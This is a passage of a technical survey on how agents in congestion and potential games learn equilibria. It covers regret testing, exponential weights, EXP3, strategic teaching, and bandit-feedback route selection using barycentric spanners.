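Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem about Jordan's game concerns smooth, deterministic motion that depends only on current strategies, so it does not cover the rules here, which all make random jumps. Hart and Mas-Colell's other theorem concerns agents that recall a fixed number of past rounds and whose probabilities must converge in every game. *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* (Young, 2007) explains that a regret tester's current hat was drawn at random and the last $s$ rounds of play do not record the draw, so the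 hat is additional memory. In Germano and Lugosi's final version, the blocks also grow without limit.

Babichenko's impossibility theorem concerns play that settles on a pure equilibrium with probability 1. Agents with moods do not settle, because they never stop experimenting. Germano and Lugosi prove that the mixed strategies converge, but the agents' actions still vary from round to round, and the agents still set rounds aside for sampling.

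None of these rules is fully distributed. Simple experimentation comes closest, since an agent needs only its current strategy and one number, the baseline cost. A regret tester has to keep a running average for every action and count the rounds of the day.

### Waiting times and tuning

Agents who search for an equilibrium by drawing strategies at random must all draw the right ones at about the same time. With two actions and ten tickets per hat, each agent has 11 possible hats. If ten agents redraw uniformly every day, they pick a given combination about once every 26 billion days. Hats with more tickets allow a better approximation but make the wait longer. Germano and Lugosi estimate that their procedure needs a number of rounds of order $\epsilon^{-C}$, where $C$ grows at least in proportion to the total number of actions across all agents.

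Trial and error has the same problem when improving moves don't lead to an equilibrium and all agents are discontent. Hart and Mansour's lower bound means that every uncoupled rule takes exponentially long in some games. In potential games, agents can reach an equilibrium by following improving moves one trial at a time, though the path may be long.

Agents that rarely experiment take longer to find an equilibrium, but frequent trials disturb the equilibrium once they reach it. If 100 agents each depart from their baseline in 1% of rounds, they all play their baselines together in only 37% of rounds. To raise this to 90%, each agent may depart in only about 0.1% of rounds. Whoever sets $\epsilon$ therefore needs a rough idea of the number of agents.

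The agents may also need a common clock. Germano and Lugosi assume that all agents use the same parameters and start their blocks together. Talebi conjectures that the version with changing parameters fails if agents are at different stages. Foster and Young's rule allows looser timing, since an agent may postpone a redraw at random or look back over several days.

### Would an agent want to follow the rule?

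An engineer who programs every radio in a network can impose a learning rule, but drivers and firms can choose their own. Schipper (2021), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, shows that players with this choice may have a reason not to learn. His example has two games, with payoffs instead of costs. Rowena chooses the row, Colin chooses the column, and each cell lists Rowena's payoff first.

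| | Game 1, Colin: a | Game 1, Colin: b | Game 2, Colin: a | Game 2, Colin: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowena: b | 16, 12 | 13, 13 | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Rowena: c | 17, 7 | 14, 6 | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

In game 1, Rowena always does better with c, and the only equilibrium is (c, a). In game 2, she always does better with b, and the only equilibrium is (b, b), where she gets 13. Colin's payoffs are the same in both games. If he uses an uncoupled rule that leads to equilibrium in every game, Rowena can behave in game 2 exactly as she would in game 1. Colin then learns to play a, so she gets 15 instead of 13, and he gets 7 instead of 13.

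Schipper considers agents that choose learning rules by their long-run payoffs, averaged over games, and proves that no uncoupled rule can both converge to equilibrium in all finite games and be a best reply to itself. A teacher can secure on average at least the payoff of an agent that commits to an action first and lets the other respond. The result also holds for rules that are near equilibrium with probability $1-\epsilon$, if $\epsilon$ is small, so constant experimentation does not avoid it. It also holds within the class of ordinal potential games.

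The example in the table has no exact potential, so it is not a congestion game, but stubbornness can lower an agent's cost in a congestion game too. Suppose machine A has a cost of 1 when used alone and 2 when shared, while B has a cost of 1.5 alone and 2.5 shared. In both pure equilibria the two agents use different machines, and each would rather be the one on A. If both use simple experimentation with rare trials, each is equally likely to get A, and its average cost is about 1.25. If one agent always uses A instead, the learner moves to B and the stubborn agent's cost is 1. If both always use A, each has a cost of 2.

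However, Schipper finds rules that agents have no reason to abandon when they know one outcome is strictly best for everyone. The game with two identical machines is such a game, because both agents want to split and neither cares who gets which machine. A single driver among thousands may also have too little influence to teach anyone, although Schipper cites an example by Ellison in which teaching spreads through a large population. He also reports laboratory evidence that some people teach opponents who learn.

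Another response is to give up convergence to a fixed equilibrium of the single round and look for rules that agents want to follow. In a *learning equilibrium*, no agent gains by abandoning its learning rule, whatever the unknown costs are. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2007), in *Learning Equilibrium in Resource Selection Games*, construct one that also achieves the lowest total cost. Tennenholtz and Zohar (2009), in *Learning equilibria in repeated congestion games*, prove that efficient learning equilibria also exist in repeated symmetric congestion games, where all agents have the same choices and face the same costs.

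The game with the unequal machines shows how this can work. Once the agents know the costs, they take turns on A. Each agent's cost averages 1.25 per round, and their total of 2.5 is the lowest possible. If agent 2 uses A out of turn, agent 1 notices at once because its cost is 2 instead of 1, and it uses A in every round from then on. Agent 2's cost is then at least 1.5 per round, so it would have been better off waiting for its turn.

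Symmetry helps because an agent that learns its own costs also learns everyone else's, so none can do as Rowena does and pretend to have different costs. But the agents must agree on whose turn it is, count rounds and remember when one of them has broken the agreement. Agent 1 can detect a breach from its own cost alone, but a fully distributed rule gives it no separate record of the breach.

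## Exponential weights when all agents update at once

Under *exponential weights*, the most widely studied no-regret rule, every agent updates in every round. The rule therefore doesn't need a lottery to choose which agent updates, as Bournez and Cohen's load-balancing rule does, or rounds for experiments, as regret testing does. In its usual form, though, it requires each agent to learn what each of its actions would have cost. An agent that sees only its own cost has to estimate the costs of its other actions, and the errors in these estimates are the main obstacle to proving that play converges.

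### Two agents that see both costs

After each round, agent $i$ multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that is smaller for more costly actions, and then rescales:

$$x_{i,\ell}(t+1)=\frac{x_{i,\ell}(t)\,e^{-\eta c_{i,\ell}(t)}}{\sum_k x_{i,k}(t)\,e^{-\eta c_{i,k}(t)}}.$$

Here $c_{i,\ell}(t)$ is the cost of action $\ell$ in round $t$, and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose the agents in the two-machine game know the expected cost of both machines, which is $1+q$ on A and $2-q$ on B for agent 1. Let $z_1=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds that agent 1 uses A, and $z_2$ the same for agent 2. The update then becomes a subtraction,

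$$z_1'=z_1-\eta(2q-1)=z_1-\eta\tanh(z_2/2),$$

and agent 2's update is the same with the roles swapped. Two agents that start with the same strategy stay identical, so a single number describes them both:

$$z'=z-\eta\tanh(z/2).$$

The even split, $z=0$, is a fixed point. Near it, $\tanh(z/2)$ is about $z/2$, so each round multiplies a small deviation by $1-\eta/2$. The deviation dies out if $\eta<4$ and grows if $\eta>4$. In the second case the agents overshoot and crowd the two machines in turn. They repeat this every two rounds if $z'=-z$, which means

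$$\tanh(z/2)=\frac{2z}{\eta}.$$

This equation has a nonzero solution exactly when $\eta>4$. For $\eta=6$ it is $z\approx2.58$, and both agents alternate together between playing A with probability about 0.93 and about 0.07. The table shows the probability of A in each round when both agents start at 0.6.

| Step size | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
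| $\eta=1$ | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| $\eta=3$ | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| $\eta=6$ | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

In the cycle at $\eta=6$, each agent's expected cost is 1.87 per round, compared with an average of 1.5 if it had always used A. Its regret therefore grows by 0.37 per round. The no-regret guarantee of exponential weights holds only for steps that are small or shrink over time.

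The picture changes if the two strategies differ at all. Subtracting one update from the other gives

$$z_1'-z_2'=z_1-z_2+\eta\bigl(\tanh(z_1/2)-\tanh(z_2/2)\bigr),$$

so the gap between the agents widens in every round, whatever the step size. Near the even split it grows by a factor of $1+\eta/2$ per round. With $\eta=1$, $p=0.60$ and $q=0.59$, the agents at first drift towards the even split together, but after 15 updates $p$ is above 0.99 and $q$ is below 0.01. The same happens at large step sizes. Once the gap reaches $\eta$, the agents can no longer jump across the even split in the same round, and they end up on different machines.

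Two agents with a common step size therefore keep swinging only if they start with exactly the same strategy. Even then, their strategies separate if they see the costs that result from the actions actually drawn instead of expected costs. The first time one draws A and the other draws B, each learns that its own machine had the lower cost.

### Small steps, large steps and chaos

Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009) prove in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games* that, in general congestion games, play under multiplicative weights with small enough steps converges to the set of *weakly stable* equilibria. An equilibrium is weakly stable if, whenever one agent commits to one of the actions it was mixing over, every other agent stays indifferent among the actions it uses. The mixed equilibrium of the two-machine game is not weakly stable, because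 an agent whose opponent commits to A strictly prefers B.

Every pure equilibrium is weakly stable, and some mixed ones are too. For example, suppose three agents share two identical machines, with agent 1 on A, agent 2 on B, and agent 3 mixing in any proportion. This equilibrium is weakly stable because agents 1 and 2 each use only one machine, so they don't need to be indifferent between the two. But it depends on an exact tie between the machines. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the costs of each resource are drawn at random and independently, every weakly stable equilibrium is pure with probability 1. Agents may also use different learning rates, as long as all the rates are small enough.

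This affects total cost as well as stability. Load-balancing games have correlated equilibria that are exponentially worse than any mixed Nash equilibrium. A general no-regret guarantee does not exclude these equilibria, but agents that use this rule avoid them.

How small the steps must be depends on the exact form of the update. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, compare the exponential update with a linear one,

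$$x_{i,\ell}'=x_{i,\ell}\,\frac{1-\eta_i c_i(\ell,x_{-i})}{1-\eta_i c_i(x)},$$

in which the step sizes $\eta_i$ may differ between agents and need only be small enough to keep $1-\eta_i c_i$ positive. They prove that the expected potential $F$ falls in every round, in every congestion game, until the agents reach a fixed point. If the fixed points are isolated and every initial probability is positive, the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

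In their proof, Palaiopanos and colleagues handle simultaneous moves by writing a constant minus $F$ as a polynomial in all the agents' probabilities, with no negative coefficients. Its derivative with respect to $x_{i,\ell}$ is $1/\eta_i-c_i(\ell,x_{-i})$. An inequality of Baum and Eagon, known from the training of hidden Markov models, shows that multiplying each probability by the polynomial's derivative with respect to it, and then rescaling, always increases such a polynomial unless the probabilities stay the same. This is exactly the linear update, so the interactions between simultaneous moves can't cancel the decrease in $F$.

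In the two-machine game, costs go up to 2, so $\eta$ must stay below $\tfrac12$. As $\eta$ approaches this limit, the linear update takes two identical agents almost exactly to the even split in one round, but never past it.

Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that, under the exponential update, two identical agents choosing between two identical machines approach a two-round cycle from almost every starting strategy they share. In their example, which corresponds to $\eta=5$ in the units used here, each agent's probability of choosing a given machine alternates between about 0.86 and 0.14.

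In their second example, A costs 1 per user, B costs 1.4 per user, and $\eta=10$. The agents then have a three-round cycle, in which the probability of choosing A is about 0.42, then 0.9995, then 0.83. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, a cycle of length three implies cycles of every length. It also implies chaos, meaning that uncountably many starting strategies have paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close to one another and then separate.

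These results hold only under narrow conditions. Both proofs assume that the agents start with identical strategies, and the argument about the widening gap applies to the second example too. The results also require very large steps. Palaiopanos and colleagues write the exponential update as multiplication by $(1-\epsilon)^{c}$, with costs scaled between 0 and 1. In this form, the even split in the first game becomes unstable only when $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.9997. So the contrast between the two updates arises partly because $\epsilon$ means something different in each.

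Both papers assume much more information than a driver or a radio usually has. *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (Chen and Lu, 2016) describes the agents in Kleinberg and colleagues' setting as knowing the cost functions well enough to work out what every unused action would have cost. Palaiopanos and colleagues use expected costs, which no agent observes in a single round.

Krichene, Drighès and Bayen (2014), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, also let agents see every cost, but they study a continuum of agents, each too small to affect congestion. Randomness then averages out, and the potential is convex, so it has no saddle points. If every agent has low discounted regret, which gives later losses less weight, the time-averaged strategies approach equilibrium. With exponential weights and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, the strategies in each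 round also converge.

### Estimating the cost of actions not taken

An agent that sees only its own cost can still use exponential weights if it replaces the missing costs with estimates. The resulting rule is called *EXP3*. The estimate is

$$\hat c_{i,\ell}(t)=\begin{cases}c_i(a(t))/x_{i,\ell}(t)&\text{if agent } i \text{ took action } \ell,\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The division, known as *importance weighting*, makes up for the rounds in which the agent took another action. An action that the agent takes one round in ten counts ten times as much when it does take it. On average the estimate is exactly right, since

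$$\mathbb E[\hat c_{i,\ell}]=x_{i,\ell}\cdot\frac{c_i(\ell,x_{-i})}{x_{i,\ell}}+(1-x_{i,\ell})\cdot 0=c_i(\ell,x_{-i}).$$

With $p=0.6$ and $q=0.3$, agent 1's estimate for A is $1/0.6\approx1.67$ with probability 0.42, $2/0.6\approx3.33$ with probability 0.18, and 0 otherwise. The average is 1.3, the true expected cost of A.

The estimate varies more when the agent rarely uses the action. If an action always costs 1 and the agent takes it with probability $x$, the variance of the estimate is $1/x-1$, which is 0.67 at $x=0.6$ and 99 at $x=0.01$. Suppose A always costs 2, B always costs 1, the agent uses B one time in a hundred, and $\eta=0.1$. In a typical hundred rounds, the log-odds of B rise by about 0.2 in each of the 99 rounds on A and fall by 10 in the single round on B. They rise by 0.1 per round on average, as they should, but after the one round in which it observes B's lower cost,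 the agent is very unlikely to choose B for some time.

Exploration limits these jumps. The agent draws its action from

$$x_i=(1-\varepsilon)\,y_i+\frac{\varepsilon}{k},$$

where $y_i$ is the strategy that exponential weights recommends, $k$ is the number of actions, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of rounds in which the agent picks uniformly at random. No action then has probability below $\varepsilon/k$. With two machines and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the largest fall after a round on B with cost 1 is 2 instead of 10.

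Many papers use payoffs instead of costs. If the payoffs are always positive, each update raises the probability of the action just taken. In that case, exploration also keeps agents from getting stuck on one machine, which can happen with the load-balancing rule.

With a constant step and constant exploration, EXP3 is fully distributed. The agent can recover $y_i$ from its current strategy $x_i$, so it doesn't need to store the weights separately. If the step or the exploration shrinks over time, the agent also needs to know the round number, so the rule is completely uncoupled but not fully distributed.

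### Convergence when agents see only their own cost

Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos prove in *Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games* (2017) that EXP3 converges in potential games even though all agents update at once. With constant exploration $\varepsilon>0$ and steps $\eta_t=1/t^\beta$ for some $\beta\in(0,1]$, the agents' strategies converge with probability 1 to an approximate equilibrium, and the approximation error vanishes as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. In the two-machine game with $\varepsilon=0.1$, agents that favor different machines settle at $p=0.95$ and $q=0.05$, where each could still reduce its cost by 0.045 per round.

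To reach an exact equilibrium, the agents also have to reduce exploration. Cohen and colleagues then need $\beta>\tfrac12$ and exploration rates $\varepsilon_t$ that fall to zero slowly enough for

$$\frac{\eta_t}{\varepsilon_t^2}\to0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_t\frac{\eta_t^2}{\varepsilon_t}<\infty,$$

together with a limit on how abruptly exploration may change. The sum controls the total noise, because the variance of an estimate can be as large as a constant times $1/\varepsilon_t$ and a step of size $\eta_t$ multiplies it by $\eta_t^2$. For example, $\eta_t=t^{-0.8}$ and $\varepsilon_t=t^{-0.3}$ satisfy both displayed conditions. Cohen and colleagues suspect that their conditions are stricter than necessary.

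The proof starts, like Bournez and Cohen's, from the replicator equation and the potential. Because the steps shrink, later errors add up to less and less, so the random path follows solutions of the equation ever more closely and must approach the points where the potential stops improving. At some of these points, such as when both agents play A, an agent has a better action, so Cohen and colleagues need a separate argument that play cannot converge to such a point.

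The theorem covers *generic* potential games, in which a small change to the payoffs neither creates nor destroys an equilibrium. This condition excludes some ordinary games. For example, three agents on two identical machines have a line of equilibria, because when two of them choose different machines, the third is indifferent between the machines. A slight difference between the machines removes most of these equilibria.

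The theorem also says little about speed. If the limit is pure apart from exploration, the probability of each equilibrium action approaches its final value with an error of at most

$$b\,\exp\Bigl(-c\sum_{s\le t}\eta_s\Bigr)$$

for some positive $b$ and $c$. With $\beta=\tfrac12$ the error shrinks roughly like $e^{-2c\sqrt t}$, far faster than the usual $1/\sqrt t$ rate for average regret. But $b$ and $c$ are unspecified, so the agents could spend a very long time near a saddle point before this final approach begins. By contrast, when agents see every cost in a potential game, there is a bound of order $1/\epsilon^2$ on the number of rounds before mirror descent, a family that includes exponential weights, first visits an $\epsilon$-equilibrium. Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026), in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, attribute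 this bound to a 2022 paper by Anagnostides and co-authors.

Convergence here is compatible with Babichenko's impossibility theorem, which does not rule out a rule that works in all potential games.

### Why strict equilibria attract and mixed ones do not

Outside potential games, agents can't be expected to converge from every starting point, but they can still stay near some equilibria if they start close. Flokas and colleagues identified these equilibria for agents with full information in continuous time. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) extends the result to agents that move in rounds and see only their own payoffs. It covers the whole follow-the-regularised-leader family, which includes EXP3.

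An equilibrium passes their test if, for any chosen confidence level below 1, agents that start close enough to it will stay close and converge to it with at least that probability. In generic games, only strict equilibria pass. For own-payoff agents the steps must be small, add up to infinity, and satisfy

$$\sum_t\frac{\eta_t^2}{\varepsilon_t}<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_t\eta_t\varepsilon_t<\infty.$$

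The second sum limits the bias that arises because each agent responds to the others' exploratory actions as well as to their intended strategies. The schedule $\eta_t\propto t^{-0.8}$ and $\varepsilon_t\propto t^{-0.3}$ also satisfies these conditions. The common practice of making exploration proportional to the step size violates them, because the first sum is then a multiple of $\sum_t\eta_t$, which is infinite.

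Near a strict equilibrium, each agent's equilibrium action is better than any other by a definite margin, so the average update points towards the equilibrium. Giannou and colleagues track a measure of distance whose change has four parts: this push, random noise, bias, and a term in the square of the step size. They show that, with high probability, the running totals of the last three always stay small. The agents then never leave the neighbourhood. They also cannot stay away from the equilibrium, because the pushes would then add up without limit and make the distance negative, which is impossible.

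A mixed equilibrium has no such margin, because all the actions an agent uses have the same expected payoff. The agent's estimates of these payoffs still differ in any single round, and each difference moves its strategy by an amount proportional to the step size. The agents therefore cannot stay closer to the equilibrium than one step.

This part of the proof shows only that noise can push agents out of a tiny neighbourhood. It does not show that they drift further away or fail to return, as the word "unstable" suggests. In the two-machine game, agents also drift away, because the gap between two agents' log-odds grows near the even split. Jordan's game has no strict equilibrium, so agents that use EXP3 have no equilibrium there to settle on in this sense.

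### Radio users with a constant step

*Performance and Convergence of Multi-user Online Learning* (Tekin and Liu, 2011) applies EXP3 to radio users who share channels. A channel's data rate varies randomly from round to round, and interference reduces it when several users choose the same channel. A user sees only the rate it gets, so it can't tell a poor channel from a crowded one. It also doesn't know how many other users there are.

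In this version, a single constant $\gamma$ sets both the amount of exploration and the step size. When a user draws channel $j$ out of $N$ with probability $p_j$ and gets rate $h$, it multiplies that channel's weight by $e^{\gamma h/(Np_j)}$. Since $p_j$ is at least $\gamma/N$ and $h$ is at most 1, a weight grows by at most a factor of $e$ in one round.

Tekin and Liu show that as $\gamma$ goes to zero, the average motion becomes the replicator equation. They use Kleinberg and colleagues' analysis to conclude that for almost all channel qualities and interference levels, the users converge to the set of pure equilibria when $\gamma$ is arbitrarily small. Their final formula for the average motion mistakenly factors one channel's mean rate out of a comparison between two channels, which is correct only if both have the same mean rate. The line before it has the right form, and the argument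 can proceed from there.

The larger limitation is that the theorem, the only result here for a fully distributed form of EXP3, covers "arbitrarily small" $\gamma$, meaning the limit as $\gamma$ goes to zero. For any positive $\gamma$, each user keeps choosing at random in a share $\gamma$ of rounds, so play stays at best near a pure equilibrium. The theorem gives neither a sufficiently small value of $\gamma$ nor the number of rounds required.

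### Averaging before each update

Agents can also deal with noisy estimates by collecting more data before each update. Chen and Lu argue that unbiased estimates are enough for low regret but not for actual play to converge, because a single noisy estimate can push an update in almost the opposite direction from the right one. Cohen and colleagues later proved that suitably shrinking steps overcome this problem in generic potential games.

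In *Playing Congestion Games with Bandit Feedbacks* (Chen and Lu, 2015), agents instead divide time into episodes. Each agent keeps its strategy fixed for a whole episode and tries each of its routes often enough to estimate the route's average cost. It then updates by *mirror descent*, choosing the strategy that minimises estimated cost plus a penalty for moving far from the old strategy.

By their theorem, a potential function quickly comes close to its minimum and stays close. But this is a convex potential for divisible traffic, in which an agent that uses A with probability 0.75 counts as sending three quarters of its load there. In the two-machine game, every pair with $p+q=1$ minimises this function. One such pair is $(0.75,0.25)$, where each agent has an expected cost of 1.375 and could reduce it to 1.25.

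Chen and Lu acknowledge that the error can be large, though it is small in many natural cases. The error comes from an agent's own contribution to the load, so it matters less when each agent is a small part of the traffic. Unlike EXP3, the method also needs a shared schedule for the episodes.

### Regret matching and the symmetric equilibrium

Recent work has returned to agents that start out identical. According to Michou and colleagues, Anagnostides and co-authors in 2026 studied *regret matching plus* in symmetric potential games where all agents update at once. For each action, an agent using this rule keeps a running total of how much it would have saved by taking that action. It resets any negative total to zero and chooses actions in proportion to the totals. The rule has no step size to tune, but the agent has to know the costs of the actions it did not take.

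In the two-machine game, the growing totals act like a shrinking step size. If both agents start with totals of 0.06 for A and 0.04 for B, each uses A with probability 0.6. After one round with expected costs, both overshoot and use B with certainty. Two rounds later, each uses A with probability 0.53. By then the sum of each agent's totals has grown from 0.1 to about 1.7, so each new saving changes the proportions less, and the agents settle at the even split. As with exponential weights, this depends on symmetry. Michou and colleagues note that the symmetry-based result of Anagnostides and co-authors requires identical starting points and identical payoff vectors throughout.

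Michou and colleagues instead change the objective so that the symmetric equilibrium attracts agents from any start. They add a penalty for differences between the agents' strategies, which turns the saddle of the potential into a minimum. In the two-machine game, with $p=\tfrac12+u$ and $q=\tfrac12+v$, the expected potential is $2.5+2uv$, and adding a large enough multiple of $(u-v)^2$ makes the even split its lowest point. The penalty is zero when the strategies are the same, so it doesn't move the symmetric equilibrium. To estimate the penalty without messages, each agent must know how many agents there are and see how many of them used the same resources.

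## Choosing routes when only the total travel cost is seen

EXP3 keeps a probability for every action, which is impractical when the actions are routes, because even a small network can have very many of them. For example, a journey with 19 stages and two parallel roads at each stage has only 38 roads but $2^{19}=524{,}288$ routes. A driver trying a new route every day would need more than 1,400 years to try them all. Dadi and colleagues give EXP3's regret bound in a network with $m$ roads as $\sqrt{2^mT}$, which is also exponential in $m$.

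Routes share roads, so an agent can learn about many routes from the cost of one. If a learning rule uses this overlap, the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with the number of roads, even when the agent sees just its total cost.

### A probability for each road

Let $x_{i,e}$ be the probability that agent $i$ uses road $e$, called the road's *marginal*. When every action is a single machine, the marginals are the agent's mixed strategy.

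In a network with two stages, an agent first drives on road a or b, then on c or d, so its routes are ac, ad, bc and bd. If it takes these routes with probabilities 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12, the marginals are 0.7 for a, 0.3 for b, 0.6 for c and 0.4 for d. In any network, the marginals of the roads leaving the starting point add up to 1, and at each junction the probability of arriving equals the probability of leaving.

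To choose a route, the agent has to turn its marginals into probabilities for whole routes. *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple procedure for this. The agent finds the road with the smallest positive marginal and picks a route through it that uses only roads with positive marginals. It gives the route that smallest marginal as its probability, subtracts the same amount from the marginal of each road on the route, and repeats until every marginal is zero. In the example, road b has the smallest marginal, so route bc gets probability 0.3. This leaves 0.7 for a, 0.3 for c and 0.4 for d, so ac gets 0.3 and then ad gets 0.4. Each step reduces at least one road's marginal to zero, so the agent never needs more than $m$ routes.

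These route probabilities differ from the original ones, and bd has disappeared. The expected cost is the same, however, because it depends only on the marginals:

$$c_i(x)=\sum_e x_{i,e}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[C_e(1+K_{i,e})\bigr],$$

where $K_{i,e}$ is the number of other agents on road $e$. The others choose independently, so their marginals determine the distribution of $K_{i,e}$. The expected potential $F$ also depends only on the marginals.

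### Many trips before each change

*Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cui, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) proposed the first decentralised rule for congestion games in which the number of rounds needed does not depend on the number of routes. Agents still store a probability for every route, but they estimate each route's cost from the roads it uses.

All agents keep their strategies fixed for a phase of $\tau$ rounds. Each agent then uses linear regression to find road costs that explain the totals it paid, and adds these up to estimate the cost of every route, including routes it never took. Finally, it moves some probability towards the route $\hat r$ with the lowest estimate:

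$$\pi_i'=(1-\mu)\bigl[(1-\nu)\,\pi_i+\nu\,e_{\hat r}\bigr]+\mu\,\rho_i.$$

Here $\pi_i$ holds the route probabilities, $e_{\hat r}$ is the strategy that always takes $\hat r$, and $\nu$ is the step size. Moving towards the best single action is the *Frank-Wolfe* method of optimisation. The last term adds exploration through the distribution $\rho_i$, which Cui and colleagues choose to make the least certain route estimate as accurate as possible. In the two-stage network, this means taking all four routes equally often. A classical theorem on the design of experiments then ensures that the variance of the estimates depends on the number of roads, not the number of routes.

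Cui and colleagues prove that total exploitability over $T$ rounds is at most of order $n^2m^2T^{5/6}$ for large $T$, so the average falls to $\epsilon$ within about $n^{12}m^{12}/\epsilon^6$ rounds. (The comparison table of Dadi and colleagues gives $n^{11}$, but the theorem implies $n^{12}$.) If agents see the cost of each road they used, the factor $m^{12}$ in the number of rounds drops to $m^9$.

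The phases mainly serve to reduce noise, and they require a shared schedule. Cui and colleagues conjectured that one round per update would be enough. They also left open whether a rule could guarantee both low regret for each agent and convergence for the group.

### One trip per update

Panageas and colleagues found such a rule for agents that see the cost of each road they used. After every trip, an agent estimates the cost $\hat c_{i,e}$ of each road by importance weighting, as in EXP3, but with the road's marginal $x_{i,e}$ in place of the probability of the whole action. The agent then takes a gradient step:

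$$x_i(t+1)=\Pi_{t+1}\bigl[x_i(t)-\gamma_t\,\hat c_i(t)\bigr].$$

The projection $\Pi_{t+1}$ moves the result to the nearest valid set of marginals in which every useful road has probability at least $\mu_{t+1}$. This minimum shrinks over time and keeps the estimates at or below $c_{\max}/\mu_t$, where $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of a road.

Suppose the marginals of a, b, c and d are 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, as above, and the agent takes route ad, with a cost of 1 on a and 4 on d. Its cost estimates are $1/0.7\approx1.43$ for a, $4/0.4=10$ for d, and 0 for b and c. With $\gamma=0.01$, the step lowers the marginal of a to 0.686 and that of d to 0.3. The marginals in each stage no longer add up to 1, so the projection adds 0.007 to both a and b, and 0.05 to both c and d. The new marginals are about 0.693, 0.307, 0.65 and 0.35.

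If b costs 3, this trip moved some probability in the wrong direction, from a to b. But averaged over the trips the agent might have taken, the step moves 0.01 of probability from b to a. If c costs 2, the average step also moves 0.01 from d to c.

An agent that follows the rule has regret of at most about $m^2T^{4/5}$, whatever the others do. If all agents follow it with step size $\gamma_t=t^{-3/5}$, which requires only a round counter, average exploitability falls to $\epsilon$ after about $n^{7.5}m^{12.5}/\epsilon^5$ rounds. If agents know $n$ and $m$ and adjust their step sizes accordingly, the bound improves to $n^{6.5}m^7/\epsilon^5$.

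### When only the total is visible

An agent that sees only its total cost can't estimate road costs this way. In fact, it can't determine them at all. Suppose roads a, b, c and d cost 1, 3, 2 and 4. Raising the costs of a and b by 1 and lowering those of c and d by 1 leaves the cost of every route unchanged. But the agent only needs to know the costs of routes, and here three of them are enough:

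$$\text{cost}(bd)=\text{cost}(ad)+\text{cost}(bc)-\text{cost}(ac)=5+5-3=7.$$

The routes ac, ad and bc form a *barycentric spanner*, a set of routes from which every other route can be built by adding and subtracting, with no coefficient larger in absolute value than a fixed limit, here 1. The limit matters because a coefficient of 10 would turn an error of one minute into an error of ten. Dadi and colleagues trace the idea to Awerbuch and Kleinberg's 2004 work on a single agent learning routes.

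Giving every road a minimum probability, as Panageas and colleagues do, does not provide enough exploration when an agent sees only its total cost. An agent that takes ac half the time and bd the other half uses every road with probability ½, but it learns only that ac costs 3 and bd costs 7. Routes ad and bc could cost 5 each, or 1 and 9. Dadi and colleagues therefore have each agent pick a spanner route at random with probability $\mu_t$. If the spanner has $s$ routes, the agent takes each of them with probability at least $\mu_t/s$.

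Suppose the agent takes only the three spanner routes, ad, ac and bc, each with probability one third. If it takes ad and observes a cost of 5, it estimates the cost of ad as $3\times5=15$ and the costs of ac and bc as 0. Its estimate for bd is then $15+0-0=15$. The estimate for bd is also 15 if the agent takes bc, and $-9$ if it takes ac and observes a cost of 3. The average of 15, 15 and $-9$ is 7, the true cost of bd, even though the agent never drove that route. If the agent also takes other routes, the right weights come from a matrix of its route probabilities.

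The agent describes its strategy by a vector $\alpha_i$ of weights on the spanner routes. In the example, the weights $(0.3,0.4,0.3)$ on ac, ad and bc represent the marginals 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, while route bd alone has weights $(-1,1,1)$. The update is again a gradient step with a projection,

$$\alpha_i(t+1)=\Pi_{t+1}\bigl[\alpha_i(t)-\gamma_t\,\hat g_i(t)\bigr],$$

where $\hat g_i$ lists the estimated costs of the spanner routes. The projection now reserves the share $\mu_{t+1}$ for exploration.

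Dadi and colleagues also show how to construct a spanner quickly in any network without directed cycles. They mark one outgoing road as the default at each junction between the start and the destination. They then go through the remaining roads in travel order and build one route for each. This route follows an earlier route as far as the latest non-default road that leads to the new road, crosses it, and continues on default roads. In the two-stage network with c as the default, taking b before a gives the routes bc, ac and ad. The 19-stage network has 524,288 routes, but its spanner needs only 20.

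An agent using this rule has regret of at most about $m^{5.5}T^{4/5}$. The paper's comparison table gives $m^{2.8}$, but the proof of that figure uses different step sizes from the convergence theorem. If all agents use the rule, average exploitability is down to $\epsilon$ after about

$$\frac{n^{13.5}m^{13}}{\epsilon^5}$$

rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The introduction gives $m^9$ in place of $m^{13}$, but this is a slip, since the proof in the appendix ends with $m^{13}$.

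### Why separate steps lower one potential

Both gradient rules work because of a property of the expected potential. Its derivative with respect to $x_{i,e}$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{i,e}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[C_e(1+K_{i,e})\bigr],$$

which is agent $i$'s own expected cost of using road $e$. An agent that reduces its marginals in proportion to its estimated costs is therefore following the slope of $F$ in its own coordinates, without knowing $F$. When all agents do this at once with the same step size, their updates combine into a single noisy gradient step on $F$.

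In the two-machine game at $p=0.6$ and $q=0.3$, a step of $\gamma=0.1$ with exact expected costs takes $p$ to 0.62 and $q$ to 0.29. The potential falls from 2.46 to 2.4496. The two separate moves account for 0.01 of this fall, and their interaction accounts for 0.0004.

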